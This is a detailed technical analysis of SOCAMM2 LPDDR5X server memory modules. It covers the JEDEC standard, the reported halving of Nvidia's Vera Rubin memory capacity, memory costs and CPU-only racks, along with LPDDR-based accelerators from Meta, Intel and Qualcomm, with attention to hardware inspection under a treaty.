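Nvidia quickly replaced its first SOCAMM design, and published explanations differ. Tom's Hardware's *Micron sampling first 256GB SOCAMM2 memory packages to customers* relays a report that Nvidia had trouble keeping the modules from overheating in densely packed servers. Nvidia then worked with Micron, Samsung and SK hynix on the successor. Overheating is plausible, since a CPU and two GPUs would warm a module lying flat beside them even if it drew little power itself. But the article gives no temperatures and doesn't identify the affected server or the source of the report.

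AMD says manufacturers rapidly revised the earlier proprietary modules as the industry moved toward a standard that more companies could support. It does not mention heat as a reason for the change, but it does count cooling among SOCAMM2's advantages, because a horizontal module lets air pass more easily and allows a simpler cold plate, the metal block that carries heat away in a liquid-cooled server.

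3DTested lists two upgrades in SOCAMM2, a higher speed and a chip that identifies the module to the server, and neither would cool a hot module. Heat may still have delayed SOCAMM, but the known changes fit AMD's explanation better, because an identification chip matters most when the company that builds the server did not also design the memory.

### Whether SOCAMM reached GB300 servers

Sources conflict on whether Nvidia used the modules in its GB300 racks or only in workstations built around the same chip. OpenZeka's early specification and ServeTheHome's report both indicate that it used them in the racks. HotHardware's *Micron Unveils First-Ever 256GB LPDDR5X SOCAMM2 For Huge Memory Capacity Gains* places SOCAMM2 both in Blackwell Ultra, the GB300's GPU generation, and in desktop workstations such as Dell's Pro Max GB300. But the same writer says in HotHardware's *JEDEC LPDDR6 Roadmap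 Signals Major Shift to Memory-Centric Computing* that SOCAMM2 modules are used only in data centers, for example in NVL72 racks. He cites no source for either statement.

HotHardware may also have confused the two generations. The GB300 plans that ServeTheHome described in March 2025 involved the first SOCAMM, and JEDEC was still finishing SOCAMM2 seven months later.

Nvidia's current page for the rack doesn't mention modules, which is weak evidence that the rack doesn't use them. Error correction can account for the drop from 18 TB in the early specification to 17 TB, so the drop need not mean the design changed. Thirty-six CPUs with 512 GB each have 18.4 TB in total, or 17.3 TB after subtracting the space used for check bits. Both totals would be the same for modules and soldered packages.

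It therefore remains unclear whether the GB300 rack uses modules. The workstation claim is about a named product, while the claims about servers rest on an early specification, a pre-launch expectation and HotHardware's unsourced remarks. Nvidia's parts list or a photograph of a production compute tray would settle the question. The amount of LPDDR5X in the rack is well documented either way, but an owner could change it only if the rack has modules.

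### The parts of a SOCAMM2 module

A SOCAMM2 module is a narrow circuit board with four LPDDR5X packages, an identification chip and voltage regulators. It lies flat on the server's main board, whereas an RDIMM usually stands upright, with a row of contacts along its lower edge that plug into a slot.

The connector of a SOCAMM2 module has its contacts in a grid under the module, and pressure holds the two sides together. TTI's *Amphenol FCI (ACS) LP DDR5 SOCAMM Connectors*, a distributor's listing, describes a connector that needs no force to insert or remove the module. Amphenol, the manufacturer, rates it for 25 cycles, enough for repairs and occasional upgrades but not for constant swapping. The listing doesn't specify which generation of SOCAMM the connector is for.

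Each contact in Amphenol's connector can carry 1 ampere and has an initial resistance of at most 50 milliohms. A contact at both limits loses 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 volts. LPDDR5X runs at about 1 volt, so if the server supplied that voltage directly, the loss would be about 5% of the supply, and the memory would need many contacts for power alone. Regulators on the module reduce this problem by letting the server supply power at a higher voltage, which requires less current for the same number of watts, and converting it close to the memory. *Rambus SOCAMM2 Delivers Low-Power LPDDR5X Memory Performance for AI Server Infrastructure* (Cox, 2026) describes a set of chips for this purpose from Rambus, a company that makes supporting chips for memory modules. The set includes a 12-ampere regulator and a 3-ampere regulator.

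The Rambus set also includes the identification chip, called an SPD hub. SPD stands for Serial Presence Detect, a long-established method of identifying a memory module to a server. The chip keeps its data when the power is off, and the server reads that data at startup to determine what memory is present and how to operate it. JEDEC (2024) specifies the data the chip must hold on every standard LPDDR5 or LPDDR5X module. The hub on a SOCAMM2 module also provides telemetry, or readings of the module's condition during use.

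In October 2025, JEDEC added codes for SOCAMM2 to its SPD standard for DDR5, and in March 2026 it updated its SPD standard for LPDDR5X. LPDDR5X can run at full speed or in a slower mode that saves power, and the update lets a system calculate how long the memory needs to recover after switching modes.

Rambus does not list any chip that relays data or commands between the CPU and the memory on a SOCAMM2 module, so the CPU apparently drives the LPDDR5X packages directly. An RDIMM has such a chip, a register that passes commands from the CPU to the DRAM. Omitting this chip saves power and a component, but makes it harder to attach several modules to the same wires. Manufacturers therefore increase capacity mainly by putting larger dies, or more of them, into each package.

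### Capacity and bandwidth

Micron's largest module shows how far this can go. Each die holds 32 gigabits, which is 4 GB, and Micron puts 16 dies in a package and four packages on a module:

4 GB × 16 × 4 = 256 GB

The module has 64 dies. The title of TechRadar's *Micron launches a 256GB SOCAMM2 memory module using 64 32GB LPDDR5x chips* gives gigabytes instead of gigabits, since 64 chips of 32 GB would hold 2 TB. A package of 16 dies has as many DRAM layers as the tallest HBM4 stack, so the number of layers cannot distinguish the two kinds of memory.

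Micron's previous module held 192 GB. If it also had 64 dies, each die held 3 GB, or 24 gigabits, and the whole increase in capacity came from higher-capacity dies.

| | 192 GB module | 256 GB module |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of each die | 24 gigabits (calculated) | 32 gigabits |
| Capacity of each package | 48 GB (calculated) | 64 GB |
| Four modules | 768 GB | 1 TB |
| Eight modules | 1.5 TB | 2 TB |

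Bandwidth depends on the width of the module, which JEDEC's announcement of SOCAMM2 does not give. The LPDDR5X version of CAMM2 is 128 bits wide. If SOCAMM2 has the same width and reaches the top speed of 9.6 gigabits per second on each data pin, its peak bandwidth is

128 × 9.6 ÷ 8 = 153.6 GB/s

One module would then deliver three times the bandwidth of a DDR5 RDIMM at 6,400 megatransfers per second, and eight modules would deliver about 1.2 TB/s. A single HBM4 stack, at 2,048 GB/s, has more bandwidth than 13 modules. The difference is even larger relative to capacity. At peak bandwidth, a CPU needs 1.7 seconds to read a full 256 GB module, while a GPU can read a 36 GB HBM4 stack in less than 0.02 seconds.

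The largest modules may not reach the top speed, because adding dies to a channel tends to slow LPDDR5X. Larger dies can increase capacity without adding dies, which may be one reason Micron developed the 32-gigabit die.

The common claim of 2 TB per CPU assumes eight modules, which at 128 bits each need a 1,024-bit memory interface. Grace's interface is only 512 bits wide, so Grace could connect four such modules at full width, for 1 TB per CPU and 36 TB per NVL72 rack before error correction. Tom's Hardware multiplies 2 TB by the rack's 36 CPUs to get 72 TB, more than four times the LPDDR5X in a GB300 rack. That total requires a newer CPU such as Nvidia's Vera, and Nvidia has reportedly halved the LPDDR5X capacity it first announced for Vera Rubin.

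### What JESD328 specifies, and whether JEDEC has published it

On October 20, 2025, JEDEC announced that JESD328, its standard for SOCAMM2, was nearing completion. The standard was to define the outline of a compact, serviceable LPDDR5X module for dense servers, with room for larger capacities later. It would support the full LPDDR5X data rate, up to 9.6 gigabits per second per pin, "where platform signal integrity allows". Signal integrity means that signals arrive clean enough for the receiver to read them correctly. It depends on the server's board and connector as well as on the module, so an individual server may not reach the maximum rate.

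JESD328 would also require an SPD chip for identification and telemetry, along with qualification procedures for data-center reliability. The announcement does not mention error correction, so a module can be easy to replace and still lack the protection against a failed memory chip that operators expect from RDIMMs.

The available announcements do not show whether JEDEC has published JESD328, or when. In October 2025, JEDEC warned that its board could still reject the standard. On April 6, 2026, AMD called SOCAMM2 "recently JEDEC approved" without giving a date. On April 22, Rambus (2026) advertised its chips for "JEDEC-standard" SOCAMM2 modules, and JEDEC referred to "today's LPDDR5X SOCAMM2 modules" when it announced plans for their successor the same day.

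These statements make it likely that JEDEC approved the standard between late October 2025 and early April 2026. They don't prove that it was published, because JEDEC members can see a standard before the public does and build products to a draft. JEDEC offered access to SOCAMM2 proposals as a benefit of membership. Anyone drafting a treaty or procurement rule that cites JESD328 should therefore confirm which version, if any, is in force.

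### Suppliers: samples, products and deployments

Micron has the best-documented sequence of products. According to Tom's Hardware, it began sending customers samples of the 256 GB module about six months after releasing the 192 GB version. Micron claims the 256 GB module makes inference faster. TechRadar puts Micron's full range at 48 to 256 GB per module.

Customers use samples to test memory in their own systems before they order it in volume. The samples of the 256 GB module therefore show that the product exists, but not that any data center runs servers with 2 TB of LPDDR5X per CPU.

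In April 2026, AMD wrote that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had each announced or demonstrated initial SOCAMM2 products. AMD gave no capacities, so its statement does not show whether Samsung and SK hynix had matched Micron's 192 or 256 GB.

Some SOCAMM2 modules seem to be in use. A conference abstract from SNIA, an industry association for data storage, describes LPDDR5X as "now deployed in AI data centers in SOCAMM2 form factor" but does not name the operators or their systems. According to AMD's *Navigating an Evolving Server Memory Market*, servers must be designed specifically for these modules, and few systems can use them today. Both statements can be true if a few server designs account for most of the deployment.

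### AMD's plans for 2027

AMD plans to support SOCAMM2 first in a sixth-generation EPYC server CPU code-named Verano, which it expects to release in 2027. Only some models in that generation will accept SOCAMM2, and the family will also support RDIMMs and MRDIMMs, a faster type of conventional module. AMD plans to pair Verano with future Instinct GPUs in complete AI racks, so SOCAMM2 would play much the same role in AMD's systems as LPDDR5X does in Nvidia's.

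The choice is less obvious for other servers. AMD expects MRDIMMs to reach 12,800 megatransfers per second or more. With the usual 64 data bits, 12,800 would give 102.4 GB/s per module, two-thirds of the peak calculated above for SOCAMM2 and twice that of a current RDIMM. AMD also expects conventional DDR modules to remain the standard for general-purpose servers for years because of their volume, price and reliability.

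AMD does not expect the first SOCAMM2 modules to match RDIMMs on reliability. A server with RDIMMs corrects errors inside each die and again across the module, and often has spare memory that can take over from a failed component. SOCAMM2 suppliers are working on extra chips inside the package and on features in software and the memory controller.

### The LPDDR6 version

JEDEC published the first LPDDR6 standard in July 2025, and by April 2026 it was preparing an LPDDR6 version of SOCAMM2. Two of the planned features address weaknesses of LPDDR5X in servers.

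JEDEC plans to let each LPDDR6 die use a connection as narrow as 6 bits, instead of the usual 24. Four dies could then split a 24-bit connection, each with its own wires. JEDEC expects this to allow more dies in a package, which would add capacity without putting more dies on the same wires. It mentions a density of 512 GB but doesn't specify whether that refers to a package or a module.

The other feature is a flexible reserve for check bits, which JEDEC includes in what it calls metadata. Grace always reserves a sixteenth of its memory for check bits, whereas LPDDR6 is to let an operator choose between more usable capacity and more protection. JEDEC intends to keep the effect on peak speed small.

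The LPDDR6 module was still in development in October 2026. Rambus said in an October 14 announcement, reproduced by Design & Reuse as *Rambus Advances Power-Efficient AI Infrastructure with Industry-Leading PMIC Designed for LPDDR6 SOCAMM2*, that it was sending samples of a power-management chip for the module to selected customers. The chip converts the server's supply to the voltages the memory needs, switches them on in the right order and protects against faults.

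JEDEC describes LPDDR6 SOCAMM2 as an upgrade path from the LPDDR5X module. That path is probably meant for companies designing new servers rather than owners upgrading existing ones. LPDDR6 connects to the CPU at a different width, so a CPU built only for LPDDR5X could not use the new module even if it physically fit.

### What a common standard changes

Memory makers built SOCAMM for one customer, Nvidia, which could change the design or drop it. They can sell SOCAMM2 to Nvidia, to AMD from 2027, and to any other company that designs a suitable CPU. Rambus can sell the same supporting chips to every module maker, and operators can look for replacements from more than one supplier.

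The standard does not create new sources of DRAM. Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also make the HBM, so they decide how much of their output goes to each product. A published module design would be easier for a fourth manufacturer to adopt than Nvidia's private one, but that manufacturer would still have to produce dense LPDDR5X that passes a server maker's tests.

For operators, the largest change is that a server's memory capacity is no longer fixed at purchase. If the owner of a CPU with eight 192 GB modules (1.5 TB in total) replaces them with 256 GB modules, the CPU gains 512 GB without any change to the GPUs or their HBM. The eight old modules can then be used in another server. HotHardware expects many operators to make such upgrades once the larger modules are available. The sales record for the upgraded server would then understate its memory by a quarter, although an inspector could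 still count the modules directly.

SOCAMM2 modules can be moved only to a server that has SOCAMM2 connectors and supports their capacity. A board with soldered LPDDR5X cannot take them. Laptop modules built to CAMM2 have a different outline, so an operator could not simply move them into a server. Exchanges between Nvidia's and AMD's servers remain untested, because AMD does not plan to release a CPU that accepts SOCAMM2 before 2027.

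## Vera Rubin: capacity announced, then reportedly halved

Vera, the successor to Grace, uses LPDDR5X on replaceable modules, so the amount of memory can differ from one server to the next. A Vera Rubin superchip joins one Vera CPU to two Rubin GPUs, and the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 36 superchips. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet lists 54 TB of LPDDR5X and 20.7 TB of HBM4 for the rack. The GB300 rack has the same amount of HBM but only 17 TB of LPDDR5X, so a count of HBM in gigabytes would give the same result for both racks.

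On June 10, 2026, the market research firm TrendForce reported that Nvidia had decided to halve the LPDDR5X in its Vera Rubin superchips. The report, *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration, Highlighting Persistent LPDRAM Supply Constraints*, attributes the decision to a supply shortage. In late November, Nvidia still listed the original capacity as the maximum.

### How the modules add up to 54 TB

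SK hynix began mass production of a 192 GB SOCAMM2 module for Vera Rubin in April 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hohe Speicherleistung für NVIDIA Vera Rubin*. The module delivers 153.6 GB/s, which matches the earlier calculation for a 128-bit module. Eight of them give a Vera CPU its announced capacity and bandwidth:

192 GB × 8 = 1,536 GB

153.6 GB/s × 8 = 1,229 GB/s

Nvidia rounds these figures to 1.5 TB and 1.2 TB/s. Multiplying 1.5 TB by 36 CPUs gives the 54 TB in the datasheet. Some analysts write 55 TB for the same rack because they multiply the unrounded 1,536 GB.

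Software may not be able to use all of Vera's memory. An October 2026 copy of Nvidia's CPU page lists error correction for the memory but doesn't explain how it works. If Vera stores its check bits the way Grace does, they take up a sixteenth of the capacity and leave 1,440 GB per CPU.

Vera has more than twice Grace's memory bandwidth, and Nvidia has also doubled the speed of the NVLink-C2C link to the GPUs, to 1.8 TB/s. That figure again counts both directions, so data can travel from the CPU's memory to the GPUs at up to 900 GB/s. Vera's memory, unlike that of the largest Grace, can supply data at that rate, so the link sets the limit. Moving the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-weight model across it would take at least 0.16 seconds.

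HBM remains much faster. The rack's LPDDR5X has a combined bandwidth of about 44 TB/s, while a November 28 copy of Nvidia's page for the rack lists 1,400 TB/s for the HBM4. The ratio is about 3%, up slightly from 2.4% in the GB300 rack. Part of the increase is due to the lower HBM4 figure, which was 1,580 TB/s in June.

Nvidia combines Vera with different numbers of GPUs, so the amount of LPDDR5X per GPU varies widely. The capacities below are from the June datasheet, except for the rack without GPUs, which has its own page.

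| System | GPUs | Vera CPUs | HBM4 | LPDDR5X listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin superchip | 2 | 1 | 576 GB | 1.5 TB |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 36 | 20.7 TB | 54 TB |
| Vera Rubin NVL4 | 4 | 2 | 1.1 TB | 1.5 TB |
| HGX Vera Rubin NVL8 | 8 | 1 | 2.3 TB | 1.5 TB |
| Vera CPU Rack | 0 | 256 | none | up to 400 TB |

The NVL8 holds less LPDDR5X than HBM because eight GPUs share one CPU. Nvidia also sells the same eight GPUs for use with x86 CPUs, and the server maker then chooses the CPU memory. An inspector who counts the Rubin GPUs at a site therefore can't work out how much LPDDR5X is there without knowing which systems the GPUs are in.

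The NVL4 seems to have about 750 GB of LPDDR5X per CPU, half of what Vera can take. Nvidia lists 1.5 TB for the system's two CPUs, and its combined total of 2.5 TB for HBM and LPDDR5X suggests that this is not a misprint. That total is close to 1.1 TB of HBM plus 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X, whereas two CPUs with 1.5 TB each would bring it above 4 TB.

### Why Nvidia reportedly halved the memory

According to TrendForce, the preliminary 2027 production plans of Samsung, SK hynix and Micron would meet only about 60% of Nvidia's estimated need for LPDRAM, the suppliers' name for the LPDDR family. TrendForce saw little room for the suppliers to increase that share. It concludes that Nvidia reduced the memory in each superchip so that it could produce more Vera CPUs.

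If Nvidia's estimate assumed full-size memory for every CPU and all the LPDRAM goes into Vera systems, then for every 100 planned CPUs, 60% of the memory it wanted would equip 60 at the original capacity or 120 at half capacity. Halving the memory per CPU would thus turn a shortage into a small surplus, which fits TrendForce's statement that Nvidia wants to ship more modules in total. The real margin is probably different, since Nvidia needs LPDRAM for other products and may not halve the capacity of every Vera.

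The reported cut would not reduce the total amount of LPDDR5X in AI servers. TrendForce says Nvidia's overall demand has not fallen, and expects that AI servers could overtake phones as the largest market for this memory between 2028 and 2030. Nvidia would buy as much as suppliers can deliver and spread it over more machines.

GF Securities, a Chinese investment bank, expected Nvidia to replace the 192 GB modules with 96 GB ones, which would cut the rack's SOCAMM capacity from about 55 TB to 28 TB and leave its HBM4 unchanged at 20.7 TB. TrendForce's June report did not give module sizes or a new total for the rack. TrendForce's news service, which works separately from the research team behind that report, published the GF Securities figures on July 28 in *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity* (2026), having got them through the technology site Wccftech.

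The figure of 28 TB implies that every CPU keeps all eight modules:

96 GB × 8 × 36 = 27,648 GB

Using smaller modules but keeping all eight reduces capacity without reducing bandwidth. Four 192 GB modules per CPU would provide the same capacity but only 614 GB/s of bandwidth, too little to fill the link to the GPUs.

How useful that capacity is depends on the workload. If each KV cache takes 50 GB, as it can in agentic work, a rack's LPDDR5X could hold about 1,100 caches for paused conversations at the announced capacity, or about 550 at half that. Even the halved capacity would exceed a GB300 rack's LPDDR5X by over 60%.

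Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, says the research firm SemiAnalysis also reported the cut from 55 to 28 TB. Coinlive is a weak source, and its report doesn't show whether SemiAnalysis and GF Securities reached their figures independently. The evidence for the cut comes mainly from TrendForce, which follows memory production closely but does not name its sources at Nvidia or the suppliers.

### What Nvidia lists and what it ships

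Nvidia's product pages do not mention a cut. A copy of the rack page from August 23 lists up to 30 petabytes (30,000 TB) of LPDDR5X for a site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 1.5 TB for each of 20,000 CPUs. The November 28 copy describes the rack as available and still lists up to 1.5 TB per superchip and 54 TB per rack.

Nvidia changed other memory figures during that time but did not change the LPDDR5X figure. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reports that in early September Nvidia lowered the HBM4 bandwidth of each Rubin GPU from 22 to 19.2 TB/s without announcing it. Nvidia also reduced the HBM4 in its eight-GPU systems from 2.3 to 2 TB.

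This is not strong evidence against TrendForce's report. "Up to 54 TB" remains true if Nvidia can build a rack with 192 GB modules, even if most customers receive 96 GB ones. But a lower HBM bandwidth applies to every GPU, so keeping the old figure would have misled every buyer.

Nvidia comes closest to confirming a smaller configuration on its page for the Vera CPU Rack, which contains no GPUs. It lists up to 400 TB of LPDDR5X for 256 CPUs, but a footnote gives 200 TB as the recommended configuration. The calculation matches the modules that GF Securities described:

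192 GB × 8 × 256 = 393 TB

96 GB × 8 × 256 = 197 TB

The footnote was already in a copy from June 17, one week after TrendForce's report, and it was still there on July 1. Nvidia doesn't explain the recommendation. It may reflect the shortage, the price of memory or what the rack's usual work requires. Together with the NVL4, however, it shows that by June 2026 Nvidia itself was planning some Vera systems with half the maximum memory.

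Other announcements point to full memory capacity. TecAdmin's *NVIDIA Vera CPU Platform* describes a rack for scientific computing that Nvidia introduced on November 16, with 192 Vera CPUs and roughly 300 TB of memory. That is about 1.5 TB per CPU, the original capacity. Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro plan to ship these racks from early 2027, the year for which TrendForce expected the shortage. The cut may apply to the Vera Rubin superchip but not to every product with a Vera CPU, or the 300 TB may be another maximum that few customers will buy.

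Some Vera Rubin racks are already in use. TechRadar, citing Nvidia's August results, places them at CoreWeave, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. None of the three appears to have published how much LPDDR5X its racks contain, and the same is true of the server makers. As of late November 2026, the evidence supports these statements:

| Source | Date in 2026 | LPDDR5X in an NVL72 rack | Kind of statement |
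|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | June | 54 TB | preliminary specification |
| TrendForce | June 10 | half the earlier capacity, no total given | analyst finding |
| GF Securities, relayed by TrendForce | July 28 | about 28 TB | bank estimate |
| Nvidia | November 28 | up to 54 TB | maximum for a product on sale |

Many racks probably hold about 28 TB, since TrendForce's explanation is specific and Nvidia had a commercial reason to make the change. A customer's invoice or the memory total reported by a delivered server would show whether this is right.

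### What the memory costs

GF Securities also estimated the price of the LPDDR5X in one rack. It put the original configuration at around $1.2 million and the halved one at around $586,000. If Nvidia reduced the memory to a quarter, the cost would fall to $293,000. Dividing each cost by the capacity gives nearly the same price per gigabyte:

| Module | LPDDR5X per rack | Estimated cost | Cost per GB (calculated) |
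|---|---|---|---|
| 192 GB | 55.3 TB | $1.2 million | about $22 |
| 96 GB | 27.6 TB | $586,000 | about $21 |
| 48 GB | 13.8 TB | $293,000 | about $21 |

The estimates assume a single price of about $21 per gigabyte. At that price, the halved configuration would save roughly $600,000 per rack, or more than $300 million for the 40,000-GPU site in Nvidia's specifications.

Bernstein, an investment firm, expects HBM4 to reach $53 per gigabyte by 2027, according to a forecast also relayed by TrendForce. The 20.7 TB of HBM4 in a rack would then cost about $1.1 million, slightly less than the LPDDR5X in the original configuration. The comparison is rough because the two prices come from different analysts and may refer to different dates, but it suggests that HBM now costs only about two and a half times as much per gigabyte as LPDDR5X, compared with more than three times in Evans's 2022 figures.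 At this price and in these quantities, LPDDR5X has become a major expense, which gives Nvidia a second reason to use less of it.

Published estimates of the whole rack's cost disagree too much to establish what share of it is memory. TrendForce's July article gives a total of $2.1 million, with memory at about 29% before any cut. That share would be $609,000, half of what the same article gives for LPDDR5X alone. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, reports a total of $7.8 million, with about $2 million for both kinds of memory, and Bernstein puts the rack at up to $9.1 million. These totals probably cover different sets of parts.

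Nvidia has responded to the shortage by using less memory and by seeking more supply. TrendForce mentions a long-term memory supply agreement with SK hynix, announced in June. The same month, *NVIDIA Taps Taiwanese Nanya Technology’s LPDDR5X Memory For Vera Rubin Platform*, by Mujtaba, relayed a report from the Taiwanese newspaper UDN that Nvidia had chosen Nanya as an additional supplier. Mujtaba names only Samsung, SK hynix and Micron as makers of HBM. If the report is correct, some of the LPDDR5X in Vera servers will come from a company that inspectors monitoring only HBM factories would have no reason to visit.

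HBM is also subject to shortages. Nvidia is considering using less of it in Rubin Ultra, a later GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. But Nvidia has to fix the amount of HBM before the GPU is assembled, whereas it can change the amount of LPDDR5X in a Vera server much later by ordering different modules.

### Racks of Vera CPUs without GPUs

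In March 2026, Nvidia introduced the Vera CPU Rack and began selling CPUs in direct competition with Intel and AMD (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia unveils details of new 88-core Vera CPUs*, 2026). Each rack has up to 256 Vera CPUs. Nvidia's specifications for the rack include no GPUs and no HBM, and the only memory they list is LPDDR5X. The rack also has BlueField-4 processors, which handle networking, storage and security.

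AI companies use these CPUs for the parts of their work that consist of running ordinary programs. Nvidia designed the rack mainly for agents and for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. In a programming task, the cycle runs as follows:

1. The model, running on GPUs, writes a piece of code.
2. A CPU runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which errors can't affect other programs.
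3. The CPU tests the result, for example by checking whether the code gives the right answers.
4. The result goes back to the GPUs. During training, it determines how the weights change. When an agent is working for a user, the model uses it to decide on the next step.

Thousands or even millions of these environments can run at the same time, and Nvidia notes that operators often give each one its own CPU core. Each Vera CPU has 88 cores, so a rack of 256 CPUs has 22,528, which is the basis for Nvidia's claim of more than 22,500 concurrent environments. Each core has about 17 GB of memory if the rack has 400 TB, and about 9 GB in the recommended 200 TB configuration, which should be enough for many programming tasks. GPUs may have to wait for slow CPUs to return results, so a shortage of CPU capacity can delay reinforcement learning even when GPUs are plentiful.

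A Vera CPU could also run a language model, though slowly. Even at half capacity, its memory could hold the 140 GB of weights in the 70-billion-weight example. Generating each token requires reading those weights once, which takes about 0.12 seconds at 1.2 TB/s, so a single user would get fewer than nine tokens a second. The 256 CPUs in a rack have a combined memory bandwidth of about 300 TB/s, more than half that of the HBM in a GB200 rack. But serving many users or training a model also takes a lot of arithmetic, which CPUs do far more slowly than GPUs. Nvidia markets the rack as an addition to its GPU racks, and nothing in its specifications suggests it could replace them.

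Hardwareluxx's *CPU-Boom um Agentic AI* reports that Nvidia delivered early Vera systems to OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and Oracle in May 2026. Nvidia's launch announcement names Alibaba, ByteDance, CoreWeave and Oracle among the cloud companies that plan to use the Vera CPU, and Tom's Hardware reports that Meta will deploy several generations of Nvidia's CPU-only systems. These announcements do not give the number of racks or the memory in each one.

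Server makers can build racks with even more memory. Supermicro offers a version with the same 256 CPUs and up to 400 TB. Hardwareluxx describes an HPE rack with up to 640 Vera CPUs but doesn't give its memory capacity. At 1,536 GB per CPU, the rack would hold 983 TB, as much as the HBM in 47 Vera Rubin racks. With 96 GB modules, it would hold half that.

A treaty that counted only HBM would miss all of these racks. How serious that gap is depends on what the treaty aims to limit. The racks supply little of the arithmetic that training requires, but developers increasingly depend on them to produce the results their models learn from.

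### Changing the capacity after delivery

SK hynix was already mass-producing 192 GB modules before the reported cut, so the shortage TrendForce describes is one of volume. Nvidia describes the modules as field-replaceable, unlike Grace's soldered memory. An operator who receives a Vera Rubin rack with 96 GB modules can therefore swap in 192 GB modules later to restore the announced capacity, provided Nvidia supports the exchange on that server.

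The upgrade would be expensive at 2026 prices. Every Vera in a halved rack already has eight modules, so the operator can't add more and would have to replace all 288 in the rack to reach 1.5 TB per CPU. At $21 per gigabyte, a full set of 192 GB modules costs about $1.2 million, though the operator could recover part of this by selling the old ones. Few operators are likely to upgrade while memory is scarce, and those who want to may not find enough modules. If production catches up and prices fall, many racks could quickly double their LPDDR5X without any sale of GPUs or HBM.

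This makes LPDDR5X harder to declare than HBM. Nvidia is working with the Japanese company Noetra on a site with 27,500 Rubin GPUs and 13,750 Vera CPUs. The site's HBM can be calculated from the number of GPUs and comes to about 7.9 PB. Its LPDDR5X could be 10.6 PB or 21.1 PB, depending on the modules, and could change from one to the other after an inspection.

An inspector would have to check each module's label or read its identification chip to tell which size a rack uses, because a rack has 288 modules in either case and both sizes fit the same connectors. Micron's 256 GB modules could raise the total further, but Nvidia's stated maximum for Vera is still 1.5 TB per CPU.

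## Accelerators that use LPDDR as their main memory

In Nvidia's superchips, LPDDR5X supplements the HBM on the GPUs. Some data-center accelerators have no HBM and keep the whole model in LPDDR. Meta has run such chips in its own data centers for years, Intel is sending samples of one to customers, and Qualcomm lets selected customers test another. All three companies designed these chips for inference.

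An accelerator without HBM is easier to manufacture. Its maker does not have to compete for scarce HBM or for the advanced packaging that joins HBM to a processor, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel details long-awaited Crescent Island AI GPU at Computex* (2026) points out. LPDDR5X has become scarce too, but it goes on an ordinary circuit board.

| | Meta MTIA, second generation | Intel Crescent Island | Qualcomm AI200, one card |
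|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 128 GB LPDDR5 | 160 GB LPDDR5X from Intel, up to 480 GB from partners | 768 GB LPDDR5X |
| Bandwidth | 205 GB/s | 1.5 TB/s | about 7.4 TB/s (calculated) |
| Power | 90 W | 350 W | up to 2.5 kW (calculated) |
| Connection | PCIe 5.0, 8 lanes | PCIe 5.0, 16 lanes | PCIe 6.0 in the rack, Ethernet between racks |
| Stated purpose | inference for recommendations | inference | inference |
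| Status in November 2026 | in use at Meta | samples, at the last report in October | evaluation by selected customers |

### Meta's MTIA

MTIA stands for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator, although the first two generations were for inference. Meta used them to rank posts and choose advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to its *Introducing Our Next Generation Infrastructure for AI* (2024). StorageReview reports that the first generation had 64 GB of LPDDR5, and SemiAnalysis puts the memory's bandwidth at 176 GB/s. For the second, Meta lists 128 GB at 204.8 GB/s and a rack system with up to 72 accelerators. Both generations use LPDDR5, so a rule covering only LPDDR5X would miss them.

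Of the three designs, only Meta's earlier MTIA chips have been used at large scale. Converge Digest lists them as deployed in production, and StorageReview's *Meta's MTIA Roadmap* reports Meta's statement that it has deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA devices. That total may include the newer MTIA 300, which has HBM.

Meta switched to HBM for the four generations it presented in March 2026. The MTIA 300 has 216 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 6.1 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware, or 30 times that of the second-generation chip. Meta already uses the MTIA 300 to train recommendation models. The later MTIA 450 and 500, which are for inference with generative AI, also have HBM, with up to 27.6 TB/s. Meta evidently found LPDDR adequate for recommendations but chose HBM for large language models, even just to run them.

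### Intel's Crescent Island

Intel announced Crescent Island in October 2025 and a year later renamed it the GPU D-series. In its October 2026 announcement, Intel lists up to 480 GB of LPDDR5X, 1.5 TB/s of bandwidth and 1.3 petaflops (1.3 million billion operations per second) in FP8, a format that stores each number in one byte. The air-cooled card draws 350 watts and fits a standard PCIe slot.

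Cards with the full 480 GB may be rare. In their presentation *Crescent Island*, Intel architects Mohan and Jiang (2026) explain that Intel's own card has 160 GB and that other manufacturers can build versions with up to 480 GB. At the $21 per gigabyte that GF Securities' estimates imply for Vera Rubin, 160 GB would cost about $3,400 and 480 GB about $10,000.

A server holds up to eight cards, which communicate through PCIe switches. PCIe gives each card 64 GB/s in each direction, about 4% of its memory bandwidth. In October 2026, Intel was still providing samples to customers and had given no date for a broad launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products*.

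### Qualcomm's AI200

In October 2025, Qualcomm announced the AI200, which has 768 GB of LPDDR per card (Qualcomm, 2025). The product page, Qualcomm's *AI200*, describes a liquid-cooled rack of 56 cards with 43 TB of memory, a combined bandwidth of 0.414 petabytes per second and a power limit of 140 kilowatts. That works out to 7.4 TB/s and 2.5 kilowatts per card.

That bandwidth is surprisingly high for LPDDR5X, but it matches Qualcomm's claims about its next model, the AI250. HotHardware's *Qualcomm Lands Meta As Major Launch Partner* reports a target of 133 TB/s per AI250 card, which Qualcomm describes as 18 times the AI200's bandwidth. Dividing 133 by 18 also gives 7.4 TB/s. Both figures come from Qualcomm, so the match shows only that its claims are consistent.

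The AI200 card probably has at least four processor dies, though Qualcomm doesn't give a number. At 9.6 gigabits per second per pin, reaching 7.4 TB/s takes 96 memory packages with 64 bits each, and 8 GB in each package would give exactly the card's 768 GB. On Wu and colleagues' estimate of 4.1 mm of die edge per package, the connections need almost 400 mm of edge, while the largest die that lithography can print has a perimeter of 118 mm. Comparing one AI200 card with one GPU would then mean comparing several chips with one package.

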